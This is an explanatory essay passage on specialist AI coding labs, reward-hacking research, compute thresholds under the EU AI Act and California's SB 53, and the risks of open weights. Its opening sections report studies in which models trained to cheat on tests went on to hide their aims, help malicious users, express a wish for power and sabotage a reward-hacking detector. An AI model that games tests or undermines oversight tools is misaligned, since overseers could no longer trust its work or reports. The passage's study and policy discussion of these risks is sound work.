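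Several experiments have tested whether models that learn to cheat on tasks also misbehave in other ways. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models to imitate about a thousand examples of cheating on small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. The models then cheated in new settings. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also began to give harmful advice and express a wish for power, although the examples contained neither.

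That experiment used imitation, which is not how most cheating arises. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied cheating under more realistic conditions in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments that Anthropic had used for its own models and knew to be vulnerable. After learning to cheat, the model was also more likely to cooperate with malicious users and hide its aims. When asked to work on a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the program 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary conversations then made it behave well in conversation, but some misbehavior remained when it worked as an agent.

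When the model was told during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehavior disappeared. This suggests that the model had been learning both a trick for passing tests and something about what kind of agent it was.

In a related paper, first released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class.

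The results show that the spread can begin with coding tasks, where specialists do most of their reinforcement learning, but not how often it happens in a normal product, because all three teams created the conditions they wanted to study. Poolside and Cursor look for cheating and have described what they found in unusual detail. But checking whether an agent copied a fix won't show whether the same training made the model less honest about other things. That requires separate tests, including some in which the model works as an agent.

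### Compute thresholds in the law

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both use training compute to decide which models need the most oversight. For Laguna M.1, the rule of thumb is

6 × 23.4 billion active parameters × 30 trillion tokens ≈ 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish certain information when they release a model and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework.

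| Model | Estimated operations | Share of EU threshold | Share of California threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna S 2.1, if it saw 30 trillion tokens | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 14% | 1.4% |
| Laguna M.1 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 42% | 4.2% |
| Composer 2.5, very roughly | 1.9 × 10²⁵ or more | 190% | 19% |

The estimates for the Laguna models leave out post-training, but M.1 would need more than twice its pre-training compute to reach even the European threshold. Poolside still has to meet the Act's basic duties for general-purpose models, such as summarizing its training data, with some exemptions for open weights. It has to test for dangerous abilities only if the European Commission designates the model as a systemic risk, which the Commission can do even below the threshold. SB 53 has no similar provision for models below its own threshold. A capable specialist lab can therefore fall outside most of the rules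 without trying to avoid them.

Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model that activates 32 billion parameters and was trained on at least 15 trillion tokens, which took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. If that is 15% of Composer 2.5's total, as Cursor's figure implies, the total is about 1.9 × 10²⁵. The Commission's guidelines treat a company as the provider of a modified model if it uses more than a third of the original compute to modify it, and Cursor used more than five times the original compute. A company that starts from someone else's open model may therefore face stricter duties than one that trains from scratch. The estimate is rough, since Cursor may count some computing that the rules leave out.

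Compute is an attractive measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is a poor guide to ability across different models. S 2.1 probably took about a third of M.1's pre-training compute, yet it scored about ten points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. If automated research finds ways to train with less compute, more capable models will fall below any fixed threshold. Protein and DNA models may fall outside both laws regardless of compute, because the laws cover models with general uses. Regulators would do better to combine the compute threshold with tests of what a model can do, and let either one trigger the stricter duties.

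### What specialists publish about safety

Few specialists publish much about safety beyond what the law requires. METR listed twelve companies with a policy for severe risks, and Magic, with its AGI Readiness Policy, was the only coding specialist among them. SpaceXAI, which now owns Cursor, was also on the list under its old name, xAI.

Information about individual models is also uneven:

| Developer | What it has published | What is missing from those tests |
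|---|---|---|
| Poolside | Coding scores, full records of S 2.1's attempts, checks for cheating | Help with cyberattacks or other serious harm |
| Cursor | Coding scores, accounts of reward hacking | A system card for Composer 2.5 |
| Recursive | Four coding scores and two for following instructions | Dangerous abilities, misbehavior as an agent |
| Arc Institute | Evo 2's data exclusions and the reasons for them | Lasting protection once others retrain the model |

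Poolside's records cover only benchmark tasks, and a model that never tries to break into a system during a benchmark may still be capable of it. A company may also run private tests, but customers and regulators can't rely on tests they don't know about. Poolside evidently has the tools and staff to run more tests than it has published.

Cost may be a fair objection to testing for a very small company, but it is less convincing for one that can afford thousands of GPUs. Industry groups or governments could share standard tests for cyberattacks and agent misbehavior, so a lab of 60 people wouldn't have to design its own.

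### Models that anyone can download

Poolside's Laguna models and Flint have open weights, which helps defenders. A hospital or a small software project can search its own code for security flaws without sending the code to another company, and can afford to repeat the search after every change. Outside researchers can also test the models for reward hacking or other faults without asking the developers' permission.

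Attackers can also get an open model, and nobody can see how they use it. A general lab can close an account or add a filter when it discovers misuse. Poolside can publish a safer version of Laguna, its open model, but it can't withdraw the copies people already have. If researchers later find that training gave an open model a harmful behavior, existing copies will still have it.

How much this matters depends on which other models are available. Kimi K3, also open, was far ahead of Laguna S 2.1 on DeepSWE, so withholding Laguna would not have kept strong coding ability from attackers. But K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so running it requires a room full of expensive hardware or a company willing to host it. Flint would take up about 23 gigabytes after its 71% reduction. Small models therefore add some risk by making moderate coding ability cheap and private to use, even when they are no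 more capable than the best models already available.

The benefits to defenders probably justify openly releasing models as capable as Flint or Laguna are now, but a single large improvement could change that judgment. Developers can't reverse an open release, so testing for dangerous abilities matters more before an open release than before a closed one.

### Whether narrow systems are safer

Some people think specialist models are safer. A narrow system has fewer possible uses, so its developer can test more of them. That is a good argument for a model like Chai-2, which proposes antibodies and can't send an email or change its own code. It is also a good argument for Aristotle, because Lean checks its proofs and rejects invalid steps.

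The argument that specialist models are safer because they are narrow doesn't carry over well to coding agents. These agents run commands, search the web and use whatever software they can reach, so they can take a wide range of actions even though their market is narrow. Merler's agents used code to control simulated robots, and Ivanov's used it to run a fictional company. In separate experiments by Taylor, MacDiarmid and Betley, narrow training changed behavior far outside the training tasks, which weakens the argument further.

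A second argument is that specialists add little risk because they trail the frontier. According to Poolside, S 2.1 scored well below both the July leaders and GPT-5.4 on DeepSWE. GPT-5.4 scored 52% and had been available since March, so by that test S 2.1 was at least four months behind. A company that far behind is unlikely to build the first dangerously capable model.

A specialist lab without a frontier model can still help another company build one. Poolside licensed its Model Factory to Nvidia, and Cursor's team helped SpaceXAI train Grok. In both cases, a specialist's methods moved to a company with far more computing power. Judging a specialist by how far its own model trails the frontier therefore underestimates its effect on the pace of AI research. Recursive could have a similar effect without releasing a leading model, if its research system works well on larger models.

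The benefits of AI for science could be very large. Better materials, drugs and proofs about software would help many people, and OpenAI argues that automated researchers could also work on safety. But in MacDiarmid's experiment, the cheating model tried to weaken the program that would have detected cheating, so people would need an independent way to check an automated safety researcher's results.

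Most of the other benefits don't depend on automating AI research. Periodic can interpret X-ray patterns and Chai can design antibodies without giving agents control of the next training run. Better coding agents would help both companies, for example by writing software for their robots or analysis, but using them this way is a much smaller step than letting agents direct the development of their successors.
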